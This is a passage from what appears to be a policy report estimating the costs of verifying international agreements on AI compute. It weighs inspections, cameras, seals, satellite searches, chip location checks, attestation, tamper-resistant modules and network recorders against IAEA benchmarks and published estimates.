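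Electricity meters would be poor at detecting theft. The site draws about 20 MW when it is busy, and removing 1,000 chips would reduce this by only 1 MW, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary change in workload. Meters are better at revealing undeclared chips, which would push the site's consumption above 20 MW. The operator could still hide the extra chips by running fewer of the declared ones at the same time, or by powering the extra ones from a generator that bypassed the meters.

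No inspectorate has bought this equipment for a data center, so the prices in the table are assumptions and can be compared only loosely with the IAEA's. The IAEA has about 55,600 pieces of equipment and software, which cost over 259 million euros, an average of 4,700 euros each. Its yearly instruments budget is about 18,000 euros per site under safeguards, or 108,000 euros per facility if all of it went to the 231 facilities with cameras.

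| Equipment | Purchase price (euros) | Yearly cost (euros) | Visits it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cameras at 20,000 euros each | 400,000 | 140,000 | One of the two each year |
| Seals for 625 racks at 400 euros each | 250,000 | 88,000 | None |
| Serial-number collector | 50,000 | 18,000 | None alone, but saves about one field day per visit |
| 10 electricity meters at 10,000 euros each | 100,000 | 33,000 | None |
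| **Total** | **800,000** | **280,000** | **One** |

The yearly cost spreads the purchase price over five years and adds 10% of that price for maintenance. It also includes 60 days for an analyst to review the data, including 30 days for the camera data. Inspectors would still need to visit at least once a year to service the equipment and confirm that the reported chips were real.

### Why rack seals would cause so many alarms

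Seals work well on used nuclear fuel because a storage cask can stand untouched for years, but technicians in a data center open racks all the time. At the imagined site, they would replace about 90 chips a year, as well as memory, fans, power supplies and cables. If there were nine of these other jobs for every chip replacement, technicians would break about 900 seals a year, or two to three a day. If they opened every server once a year, they would break 2,500 seals a year.

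An analyst who took 10 minutes to compare each of 900 breaks with the repair records would need about 19 working days a year. An inspectorate could manage that for one site, but not for all 100 sites in narrow coverage, which would have about 8 million chips in 250,000 racks. At the same rate, technicians would break 360,000 seals a year, or about 1,000 a day, whereas the IAEA verified 26,000 seals in all of 2023.

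Checking all of these breaks by hand would take about 34 analysts. If software could match 95% of them to a repair record, 18,000 would remain, and spending an hour on each would take about 10 analysts. But the software would also clear a theft that the operator had recorded as a repair. Equipment faults would add little work. If each of the 250,000 seals counted as one use a year, the IAEA's failure rate would mean fewer than 250 faults a year.

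Seals are also less useful for chips than for nuclear fuel. If inspectors lose track of the fuel in a closed cask, they may find it very hard to measure it again, so the IAEA has good reason to pay for an unbroken record. The agency recently approved using seals and surveillance together at a fuel store in Brazil. Inspectors who lose track of the chips in a data center can check a new random sample, which would take about 10 hours at the imagined site.

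An inspectorate could instead put seals on things that should rarely move, such as a store of spare chips or racks the operator has switched off. A laser curtain might also suit a locked store, but technicians in a working hall would keep setting it off.

### When the equipment pays for itself

At the imagined data center, the equipment would cost far more than it saved. Removing one of the two yearly visits would save 12 field days at 5,000 euros each, or 60,000 euros, while the full set of equipment would cost 280,000 euros a year. The cameras alone would cost more than twice as much as the visit they replaced.

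Equipment makes more sense at sites that inspectors visit every month. The average site in narrow coverage has about 80,000 chips and receives 144 field days a year. The number of doors grows more slowly than the number of chips, so if the cameras, meters and serial-number collector cost only twice as much there as at the imagined site, they would cost about 383,000 euros a year. If the equipment let inspectors come every three months instead, it would save 96 field days a year, worth 480,000 euros.

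Across 100 sites, the inspectorate would spend about 38 million euros a year on equipment and save 48 million on visits. The net saving of 10 million euros would disappear if a field day cost 4,000 euros instead of 5,000. Rack seals would add 353,000 euros per site, making the equipment more expensive than the visits it replaced.

The number of inspectors would fall much further than the cost, from about 280 to 95. This could matter more than the savings, because inspectors may be hard to recruit and train. Cameras and daily serial-number reports could also reveal a theft within a day or so, instead of up to a month later. In the middle and wide cases, where most sites get four visits a year or fewer, an inspectorate would do better to equip only the largest sites. The IAEA has likewise put cameras at only a minority of its sites.

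The IAEA expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will cost more than the agency has received for this in the past. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the next generation of cameras among the 17 improvements for which it most needs outside support.

Monitoring also depends on the host government's consent. Iran announced in June 2025 that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA, and it removed surveillance cameras and other monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech. In Ukraine, such equipment has helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at facilities that the war made hard for inspectors to reach. Remote monitoring can replace visits when travel is the obstacle, but not when the government no longer wants to be monitored. An agreement could at least require governments to treat the removal of a camera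 as a violation, so that the other parties would not have to prove what happened after it was removed.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Equipment inside declared data centers cannot reveal a secret one elsewhere. For that, an inspectorate would have to search satellite images, electricity data and trade records. Nobody seems to have published a budget for such a search, but a rough one is possible:

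- 50 analysts at the IAEA's average staff cost: 7.3 million euros a year
- Monthly satellite images of 500 suspicious buildings, at an assumed 1,000 euros per image: 6 million
- Trade and electricity data, also an assumption: 2 million
- Visits to 100 of the buildings, at six field days each: 3 million

The total is about 18 million euros a year. Without the visits it is 15 million, close to the 14.4 million euros the IAEA budgets for information analysis. The 6,000 images would be more than three times the 1,768 the IAEA acquired in 2023. The budget would be about the same for narrow, middle and wide coverage, because it depends on how many countries and buildings analysts search, not on how many declared sites inspectors visit.

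The figure of 500 buildings comes from a hypothetical first search. If software screened 50,000 large industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1%, analysts would have 500 false leads. They might rule out 400 using images and records and send inspectors to the other 100. A higher error rate would quickly raise the cost, as would governments refusing to let inspectors in.

Satellite images work best for large, purpose-built data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum size for reliable detection at about 10 MW, and sites above that size could still escape notice if they were underground or inside an existing factory. Radar satellites can see through clouds, and the IAEA already uses them. It also wants to use thermal infrared images more, which could help identify data centers because nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat. But many factories are hot too, so analysts would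 need other evidence to distinguish them from data centers.

Electricity data could fill part of this gap. A data center that drew 10 MW all year would use about 88 gigawatt-hours, which should show up in its supplier's accounts. But if it were built beside a smelter that drew 500 MW, it would add only 2% to the load. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Utilities and governments hold the best records, so an inspectorate might have to request them from the government it suspected.

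Trade records show where chips went when they crossed a border, and analysts could compare them with what each country declared. Purchases of transformers and cooling equipment might also point to an undeclared site. Trade records would miss smuggled chips and chips that a country made and used at home. The second gap is serious for China, which has its own chip makers. To cover those chips, an inspectorate would need production records from the factories.

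The search is therefore affordable but far from complete. More money would buy more images and analysts, but small sites would still look like ordinary buildings.

### How much would depend on national intelligence

Governments with large intelligence services can collect evidence that an international agency cannot, such as intercepted messages and reports from spies, and their satellites are better than commercial ones. An inspectorate using commercial satellite images might have a reasonable chance of finding an unhidden site above 10 MW without governments' help. It would probably get most of its leads on smaller or well-hidden sites from intelligence and whistleblowers.

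Past treaties suggest that the use of remote monitoring also depends on who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used it at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other, based on the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Their examples include the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organization, whose monitoring network has 337 facilities. But many agreements between two states date from the Cold War, when the technology was less advanced. Two powerful states could also already watch each other with their own satellites, so the ratio doesn't show that remote monitoring works better.

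The treaties often protected that kind of surveillance. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own means of monitoring and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that states would also do some of the monitoring of AI chips themselves, and argue that a multilateral AI treaty should not obstruct it. Such clauses would cost almost nothing. A ban on concealment could be particularly useful for data centers, because hiding the cooling equipment would itself be a violation.

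Intelligence from governments would cost the agency nothing, but it would create a political problem. A government might share only what embarrassed its rivals and might refuse to explain how it knew, which would give other members good reason to doubt the evidence. The agency would be safest using such tips to decide where to send inspectors, who could then look for evidence that all the parties could examine.

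Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states tend not to ask for a special inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The threshold would need careful testing. Sending inspectors out for every unexplained seal break would waste their time, so the trigger should probably require two independent signs of trouble, such as missing serial numbers and an unrecorded truck at the loading bay.

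## Pricing verification features in chips and data centers

AI chips can supply evidence that cameras and seals miss. A chip can respond to an inspectorate's messages and sign statements about itself, or an operator can attach separate hardware that records what the chip does. Chip makers and data centers would pay for most of this, so a feature that costs an inspectorate almost nothing could still be expensive for the industry.

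### Timing a chip's reply

Checking location by signal delay is the cheapest option and the closest to widespread use. It relies on trusted "landmark servers" at known places, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and could work like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
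3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied. Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot play back an old reply.
4. The server converts the time taken into a limit on the chip's distance.

The last step uses a short formula:

> maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 150 kilometers between the chip and the server. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark server in Singapore. If it replies within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometers from the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

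The method can only narrow a chip's location to a region. Moving a chip 10 kilometers changes the reply time by less than 0.07 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. According to PC Guide, Nvidia's version is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. The method could show that a chip has stayed in Malaysia, but inspectors would still have to confirm that it was in the declared data center.

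A demonstration with H100s has succeeded, according to Transformer. Nvidia now estimates locations through Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that data centers install on their servers. Owners of Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin systems can use it for free, according to Converge Digest. By November 30, 2026, the software covered over 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is under 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

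Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. If all of the world's roughly 17.5 million accelerators took part, that would come to less than a dollar per chip per year. Following up on chips that fail to reply could cost as much as the lower server estimate. If 0.1% of the chips failed to reply each month, staff would have to check on about 17,500 chips in some 2,200 servers. At one hour per server, that would take 15 people, who would cost about 2.2 million euros a year at the IAEA's average cost per employee.

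The checks would barely slow the chips. Even a check that kept a chip busy for one second every day would use about 0.001% of its time. Operators could add the feature to installed chips with a software update, as long as the chips can already sign messages.

### Signed statements about identity and workload

The signature in a location check shows only which chip replied. A fuller attestation also shows what software the chip is running:

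1. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a "hash" of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware.

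Nvidia includes this kind of check in Fleet Intelligence. It would have helped in the Super Micro case, because a non-working replica with a copied sticker cannot produce a valid signature. The check therefore makes a chip's location more certain and a chip register harder to falsify, but it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

Attestation would also have to cover the workload to provide assurance about how a chip is used. Each layer of software would check the next before starting it, and the chip would sign a log with fingerprints of the program, model and data. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any other technical method. But their list of unsolved problems includes checking a workload that someone is trying to disguise. Verifiers would also need a way to confirm that the finished chip matches its published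 design, since a hidden change in the circuits could make every signature worthless.

Identity checks are already on the market. According to Nvidia's installation guide, however, they are limited to Blackwell and newer chips, and Hopper chips can use Fleet Intelligence only without attestation. The location demonstration used signed replies from H100s, which are Hopper chips, so the obstacle may be software that Nvidia could change. Workload attestation is still a research project, and Baker and colleagues warn that operators may have to replace chips whose security features are weak.

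Checking a chip's identity costs little more than checking its location if the chip already supports identity checks. An international inspectorate would need its own verification servers, because Nvidia's customers currently send the evidence to a service that Nvidia runs. The cost of workload attestation is much less certain. The most optimistic expert view cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board was that developing it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars. If development cost $50 million and chipmakers spread that over 10 million chips, it would add $5 to the price of each chip.

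### Tamper-resistant modules

Attestation fails if somebody learns a chip's secret key. A government that holds the chip could open it in a laboratory, read the key and use another computer to sign false statements. A tamper-resistant module is meant to prevent this:

1. A small security processor stores the key and signs statements, separately from the accelerator's main circuits.
2. A mesh of fine wires or a set of sensors detects attempts to cut or open the module.
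3. If it detects an attempt, the processor erases the key.
4. The chip can no longer produce a valid signature, so inspectors know that they need to examine it.

The module protects evidence about both location and use, but it provides evidence about the workload only if makers also route the chip's data through it.

Chipmakers could build the module into the accelerator, or operators could put a tamper-resistant case around a whole server. Only the case would work for chips already installed. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop both designs, and a built-in module could then ship only in a new generation of chips.

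*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system for rival states, says that any such protection is unlikely to be enough without guards or cameras. It assumes an attacker with a government's resources and says that full protection against such an attacker is unlikely in the near future, if ever.

A case at an assumed price of $2,000 per eight-chip server would add $250 per chip, or $5 million for the hypothetical data center with 20,000 H100s. A built-in module at an assumed $50 per chip would add $1 million.

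The case could also make repairs more expensive. Technicians would have to open servers for many of the roughly 900 repairs they make at the site each year, and someone the inspectorate trusts would need to restore the keys afterwards. If that took an hour each time, it would take about 110 working days a year, compared with the 24 field days inspectors would spend there. A module inside the chip would avoid this problem, because technicians could replace a fan or power supply without disturbing it.

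### Network recorders and a trusted cluster

Separate devices could record the work instead, without relying on the accelerator at all. This makes them attractive for checking how existing chips are used. *A system overview* describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Recorders copy the data that passes between servers and compute hashes of it.
2. They sign the hashes and send them to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.
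3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. Any alteration would change the hash.
4. Computers in an isolated room rerun the selected work and compare the results with the record.
5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

In a draft, Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Each government would supply its own machines, so the two sides wouldn't need chips they both trust. A discrepancy between the machines' results would start an investigation.

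Rerunning all of the work would require as much computing as the original, but a large violation would show up in a tiny sample. A prohibited training run of 10^25 operations would occupy 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or about 864,000 server-hours with eight chips per server. If the verifier sampled one server-hour in 288,000, it would pick three from that run on average and have a 95% chance of picking at least one. If the operator disguised the run so well that only one rerun in 100 exposed it, the verifier would have to sample one server-hour in 2,880 for the same chance of detection. Rerunning this larger sample would still occupy only one server at the imagined data center.

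In practice, the cluster would have to be much larger, because the most advanced models do not fit on one server. Setting aside 200 chips, or 1% of the site's total, would cost $6 million at $30,000 each. Detecting smaller violations would also require many more reruns. The hardest case in the draft is someone using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which might take only minutes of computing.

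The operator also has to be able to produce the recorded data when challenged. If each of the 20,000 chips sent 5 gigabytes a second on average, the site would generate more than 8 million terabytes a day. That is far too much to store, so the operator would have to keep the inputs and regenerate the traffic exactly. Ordinary AI calculations can give slightly different results each time because chips add numbers in a different order, and forcing the results to repeat exactly may slow the chips down.

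The draft aims for a system that operators could install in existing data centers within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. Baker and colleagues agree that some recorders could work with existing chips, but say that the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only the work its operator declared.

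The draft sets a target for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The chips at the hypothetical site would cost $600 million, so these limits come to $60 million and $6 million. The 200-chip cluster alone would use up the $6 million, leaving nothing for recorders.

### Fifty dollars a chip

If a new security feature cost $50 per chip and makers added it to 10 million chips a year, the total would be $500 million a year. That is about two and a half times the IAEA's regular verification budget, which is about $197 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. But the feature would add only 0.17% to the price of a $30,000 chip.

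Two of the three numbers in the example have some support, but the $50 is an assumption. Between 19 million and 23 million H100-equivalents seem to have entered operation in 2026, which would be about 10 million chips if each equaled two H100s. At Epoch's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200, a $50 feature would be 0.16% to 0.2% of the chip's price.

The table uses the same calculation for each option. The cost in the first row recurs every year while the chips are in use. The other rows show what it would cost to equip one year's production.

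| Option | Cost per chip | Cost for 10 million chips | Share of a $30,000 chip | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | $0.25–$1.25 a year | $2.5–$12.5 million a year | Under 0.01% | Published estimate for the servers |
| Workload attestation | $5 | $50 million | 0.02% | Based on an optimistic expert view |
| Module inside the chip | $50 | $500 million | 0.17% | Assumption |
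| Case around the server | $250 | $2.5 billion | 0.8% | Assumption |
| Network recorders and cluster | $300–$3,000 | $3–$30 billion | 1–10% | Design targets |

The example greatly overstates the cost of location checks, because many chips share the same servers and firmware. It may understate the cost of a new module. If five chip makers each spent $100 million developing one and recovered the money over three years of sales, that would add about $17 to the $50.

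Of these options, only location checks would fit easily within the budget of an agency like the IAEA. Such an agency could not afford modules or recorders for the whole industry, but data centers could pay for a $50 module without raising their prices much.

### The price of lost computing time

A feature can also reduce how much work the chips do. The yearly cost of this verification overhead is:

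> share of capacity lost × price of the chips ÷ years they last

At the imagined data center, losing 1% of capacity would waste $6 million worth of chips, or $1.2 million a year over five years. The $50 modules would cost $200,000 a year over the same period, so any slowdown greater than 0.17% would cost more than the modules. Chip makers might save money overall by spending more on circuits that run the security functions without slowing the main processor.

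If each H100-equivalent costs $30,000, losing 1% of the computing power of the world's 35 million would cost about $2.1 billion a year, more than ten times the IAEA's regular verification budget. The true figure may be lower because newer chips probably cost less for the same computing power. By the same calculation, a one-second location check each day would cost about $2.4 million a year.

An inspectorate could reduce the overhead by monitoring only large clusters. It could also check some workloads less often, as long as operators could not predict which ones. A feature that encrypts data or forces calculations to repeat exactly is harder to use selectively, because a violator would run prohibited workloads while it was off.

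Published designs for verification features rarely include cost measurements from a working data center. A trial on a few hundred chips could show how much each feature slows ordinary training, and that slowdown might affect the total cost more than the price of the equipment.

### How long before most chips have a feature

A feature that needs new circuits spreads only as fast as owners buy new chips. If the world's computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, the share with the feature after t years of sales is:

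> share with the feature = 1 − 1/g^t

The next table assumes that every new chip has the feature. In the row without growth, owners replace a fifth of their chips each year.

| Growth of world compute | Half has the feature after | 90% has it after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year, as since 2022 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| No growth, chips last five years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

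If chipmakers needed three years to build a verification module into new chips, an agreement reached at the start of 2027 would affect no chips before 2030. The module would then reach 90% of the world's compute around the end of 2031 at the present rate of growth, or in mid-2034 without growth. Reaching 90% of chips by number would take longer.

These percentages can be too reassuring, because chips without the feature would keep working even as their share of the total fell. Today's stock is large enough for about 11,000 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations. If only 1% of it were still in use in the 2030s, it could support more than 100. An agreement would have to require owners to retrofit older chips, bring them under inspection or prove that they had scrapped them.

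A software feature avoids the wait for new hardware. Nvidia announced the forerunner of Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and operators had it running on 100,000 chips within a year. At that pace, reaching 17.5 million chips would take well over a century, so voluntary adoption would not be enough. Requiring the software could make adoption much faster, since installing software on a cluster takes far less time than replacing the cluster's hardware.

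### The Chip Security Act and the chip makers

The US Chip Security Act may soon create the first broad requirement of this kind. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

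The most detailed recent wording is from June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the Act as an addition to the House defense bill, and Eastland's sources say the final negotiations changed little. If the June deadlines survive and the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to:

- report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs by late July 2027
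- propose rules by late September 2027
- require a security mechanism for exported AI chips by the end of 2027
- assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028, which it could make compulsory within a further two years

Instead of a location check, exporters could use regular audits or statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could presumably use such statements for data centers they run abroad. The statements would be cheap, but the government would be relying on the company's word rather than a signature from each chip.

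The June text would exempt chips in the United States, which has most of the world's known AI compute. It would not direct the department to require features that could disable a chip, such as a kill switch, or new hardware for location checks. The law would therefore promote location checks and identity attestation but do little to develop modules or network recorders for verifying how chips are used.

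In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need 10 more employees to carry out the Act, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. It expects the bill's information requirements to cost companies less than $214 million a year, not including the security mechanisms. The office did not have to price the mechanisms because US budget rules do not count the conditions of an export license as a burden imposed on companies. Commerce's report in 2027 could provide the first official estimate of their cost.

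An industry group that includes Nvidia has resisted chip tracking, arguing that it was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also rejected controls that could disable its chips remotely without the user's consent.

Nvidia first presented its chip-tracking software as an optional service that customers would install themselves. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect equipment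 after delivery but has not said what will happen to customers who refuse to comply.

The change came as Congress was investigating how Nvidia chips had reached China, and it may help the company influence the rules. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Act could add compliance costs but that Nvidia's own requirement might ease some lawmakers' concerns. Other American chipmakers, such as AMD, would face the same obligations on exported chips, but Huawei would not because its chips are not subject to US export licensing.

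Even if chip makers were required to track their chips, independent verification would require an inspectorate to receive the chips' replies directly and choose for itself which ones to check in person. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted every one of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected diversion, but the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on November 23, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

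### Security holes, customer trust and tampering

Any feature that answers outside messages gives attackers another way to target a chip, and a flaw in widely used firmware could affect millions of chips. A central list of chip locations would also be valuable to spies. These risks differ between features. A location check, for example, only needs to return a signed number and doesn't need to be able to stop the chip. Makers can also publish the code for operators to inspect, as Nvidia has done with the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers.

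The working draft proposes that network recorders be simple devices that nobody can reprogram. Confidential data would stay in the data center, and only hashes would go to the verifier. This would reduce the danger considerably, but an operator would still have to worry about what happens in the isolated room where the verifier's computers handle its data.

Customers may refuse to buy chips they think a foreign government controls. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the allegation and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption that officials could unlock, as a warning.

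Lost sales could easily cost more than the feature itself. Nvidia earned a little over $102 billion from data-center computing products in the year to January 2025, so losing 0.5% of that would have cost about as much as adding a $50 feature to 10 million chips. The best remedy is an international agreement under which every major maker adopts the same feature, so that customers would gain nothing by switching. A US law alone cannot achieve this. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put American companies at too much of a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

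The hardest objection is that a state that owns the data center could practice on its own chips until it found a reliable attack. It could then extract the chips' keys and use ordinary computers at the declared site to answer location checks, so the accelerators themselves could be anywhere.

If every chip has a different key, the state would have to extract 3,200 keys to move 3,200 chips this way. Inspectors could still discover the deception by looking in the racks. At the imagined data center, a random sample of 18 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 3,200 missing chips. It would be much worse if the state stole the key that the maker uses to certify its chips, because the state could then create as many valid identities as it liked.

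Rack inspections would not detect chips that stayed in place but signed false statements about their workload. Network recorders could provide a second source of evidence, but the state might try to tamper with those too. *A system overview* argues that the attacker's need for secrecy helps the verifier, because a state that wants to appear compliant must defeat every layer of monitoring at the same time, and a single detected mistake would expose it.

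That argument is persuasive only if inspectors can tell an attack from a fault. A failed signature might mean stolen keys, a software bug or a random chip error. The draft therefore proposes that both sides test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate other alarms, with the operator disclosing more at each stage. Without this procedure, a violator could dismiss every warning as a malfunction.

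## Adding up the cost and checking it against published estimates

The inspectorate is the easiest part of the total to price. At the IAEA's all-in cost of about 12,200 euros per field day, the field days would cost roughly 175 million euros a year for narrow coverage, 440 million for middle coverage and 490 million for wide coverage. That rate includes the instruments the IAEA installs at sites, which make up about 15% of its verification budget. The table shows that 15% on a separate line without counting it twice.

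| Million euros a year | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and headquarters | 150 | 375 | 420 |
| Site equipment | 25 | 65 | 70 |
| Timed location checks | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Checking location** | **190** | **455** | **505** |
| Security modules in new chips | 435 | 435 | 435 |
| Lost capacity (1% at covered sites) | 840 | 1,330 | 1,590 |
| **Checking location and use** | **1,465** | **2,220** | **2,530** |

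All of these figures are simple calculations, with euros converted at $1.15. The cost of location checks is the top of the range that Avellar and Grunewald quote, plus the cost of staff to follow up on chips that don't reply. The cost of modules is an assumed $50 per chip for 10 million new chips a year, wherever those chips end up. The cost of lost capacity is based on a value of $30,000 per H100-equivalent, spread over five years.

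Checking how chips are used makes the total five to eight times larger, and almost all of the increase falls on chip makers and data centers. The lower total leaves out the network recorders that might be needed to see what the chips are doing. The stricter design target for recorders in *A system overview* is 1% of the price of a year's new chips. At that target, they would cost about 2.6 billion euros, more than everything else in any column.

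### Is the IAEA's rate right for chips?

The IAEA's all-in rate could be too high for a compute inspectorate. Doing without laboratories would save about 900 euros per field day, and raising each inspector's time in the field from 51 to 100 days a year would save about another 1,400 euros.

A larger problem is that the rate makes every headquarters cost grow in step with inspections. Pricing the parts of middle coverage separately avoids this:

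- 36,000 field days at the direct cost of 5,000 euros: 180 million euros
- 36 analysts to read declarations: 5 million
- Searching for undeclared sites: 18 million
- Cameras, meters and serial-number collectors at the 100 largest sites: 38 million
- 50 technical specialists, an assumed number: 7 million
- Training, computer systems and management, at the IAEA's present spending: 46 million

The total is 294 million euros, a third less than the 440 million from the all-in rate. The same method gives 183 million for narrow coverage and 322 million for wide. The two methods agree on narrow coverage because it involves about as many field days as the IAEA's own work. For a larger agency, the true cost probably lies between the two methods' estimates, since management and computer systems would grow somewhat but not need to double or triple.

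The estimate of 12,200 euros may also be too low, and the clearest reason is pay. The Congressional Budget Office expects employees who handle AI chip rules at BIS, the US export-control agency, to cost $240,000 each. That is about 43% more than the average cost per employee in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards. If a compute inspectorate had to pay as much, and staff costs were 74% of its budget, as they are at the IAEA, a field day would cost about 16,100 euros.

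An independent agency would also need its own administration, and including a share of the IAEA's administrative costs raises the rate to about 15,600 euros. Inspection methods would need more frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA spends 9.5 million euros a year on methods, planning and training, so tripling that would add only 19 million a year.

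Secrecy would mostly lengthen visits instead of making each day more expensive. If escorts and security checks added one day to every visit under middle coverage, the inspectorate would need 48,000 field days, and its cost would rise from 440 million to 586 million euros.

Most of these possibilities fall between 8,000 and 16,000 euros per field day. At those rates, an inspectorate with middle coverage would cost about 290 to 575 million euros a year.

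### What other people have estimated

Only a few people seem to have published figures for the cost or staffing of compute verification, and none of the figures below covers a complete international inspectorate. Much of the literature discusses cost without giving numbers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that hiring inspectors would cost something and that extra physical security could be expensive. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect some agreements to require "major investments" in verification infrastructure. Krawec rates the technical, institutional, political and timing feasibility of using 24 IAEA tools for AI, but not their cost.

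The most direct comparison with nuclear safeguards comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker makes rough calculations of three burdens:

1. **Visits.** The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, so a similar number of visits could cover each of them several times.
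2. **Items examined.** The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimates that it examines another 140,000 items during inventories. For chips, the comparable number is 58,000 to 580,000 a year.
3. **Lost output.** Baker assumes that inspections cost the average nuclear facility two days of production a year, or about 0.002% of the world's economic output. Chip inspections would cost 0.006%, even if AI chips produced all of that output.

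Baker concludes that inspecting chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or roughly the same, which could mean up to ten times as much. The assumptions lean toward a high cost. Baker calculates the number of chips to examine from a stock of 2.5 billion, more than 100 times the number probably in operation today. The same formula gives only about 4,000 examinations for a stock of 17.5 million chips and a goal of detecting the misuse of 10,000 chips for a year.

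However, Baker's conclusion covers only the direct cost of inspections. It assumes that researchers first develop affordable hardware for verifying how chips are used and that inspectors can monitor chip factories without interrupting production. Baker also warns that the calculations are too rough to be robust predictions.

The other published figures have narrower scopes.

| Source | Year | Scope | Method | Result |
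|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 2023 | Large training runs worldwide | Random samples from 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 | 232 inspectors |
| CNAS | 2023 | Exported chips | Registry and sampling, mostly by mail | 33 staff |
| Schneider and colleagues | 2023 | Smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer | Random inspections | 5,000 inspections a year |
| Baker | 2023 | Large-scale training worldwide | Comparison with IAEA inspections | 58,000–580,000 chips examined a year |
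| Grunewald | By 2026 | Exported chips | Private on-site audits | $2.5 million a year per million chips |
| Avellar and Grunewald | 2026 | Location of exported chips | Timed replies | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2026 | Running the Chip Security Act | Workload of similar US rules | 10 staff, $12 million through 2031 |

Cost estimates for the hardware used in checks have even less support. The only sources are the expert views cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board and the design targets in *A system overview*. Those targets reflect what the paper's author thinks governments and companies would accept, not findings about what the equipment costs.

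### Why the estimates differ so much

Shavit's estimate covers 10 million fast chips, or 30 million H100-equivalents. Scaling it to today's worldwide total of 35 million gives about 270 inspectors. At the IAEA's verification budget of about 623,000 euros per inspector, they and their support staff would cost roughly 170 million euros a year, close to the cost of the inspectorate under narrow coverage. But Shavit assumes that chips already record what they compute, so this figure excludes the cost of adding that feature.

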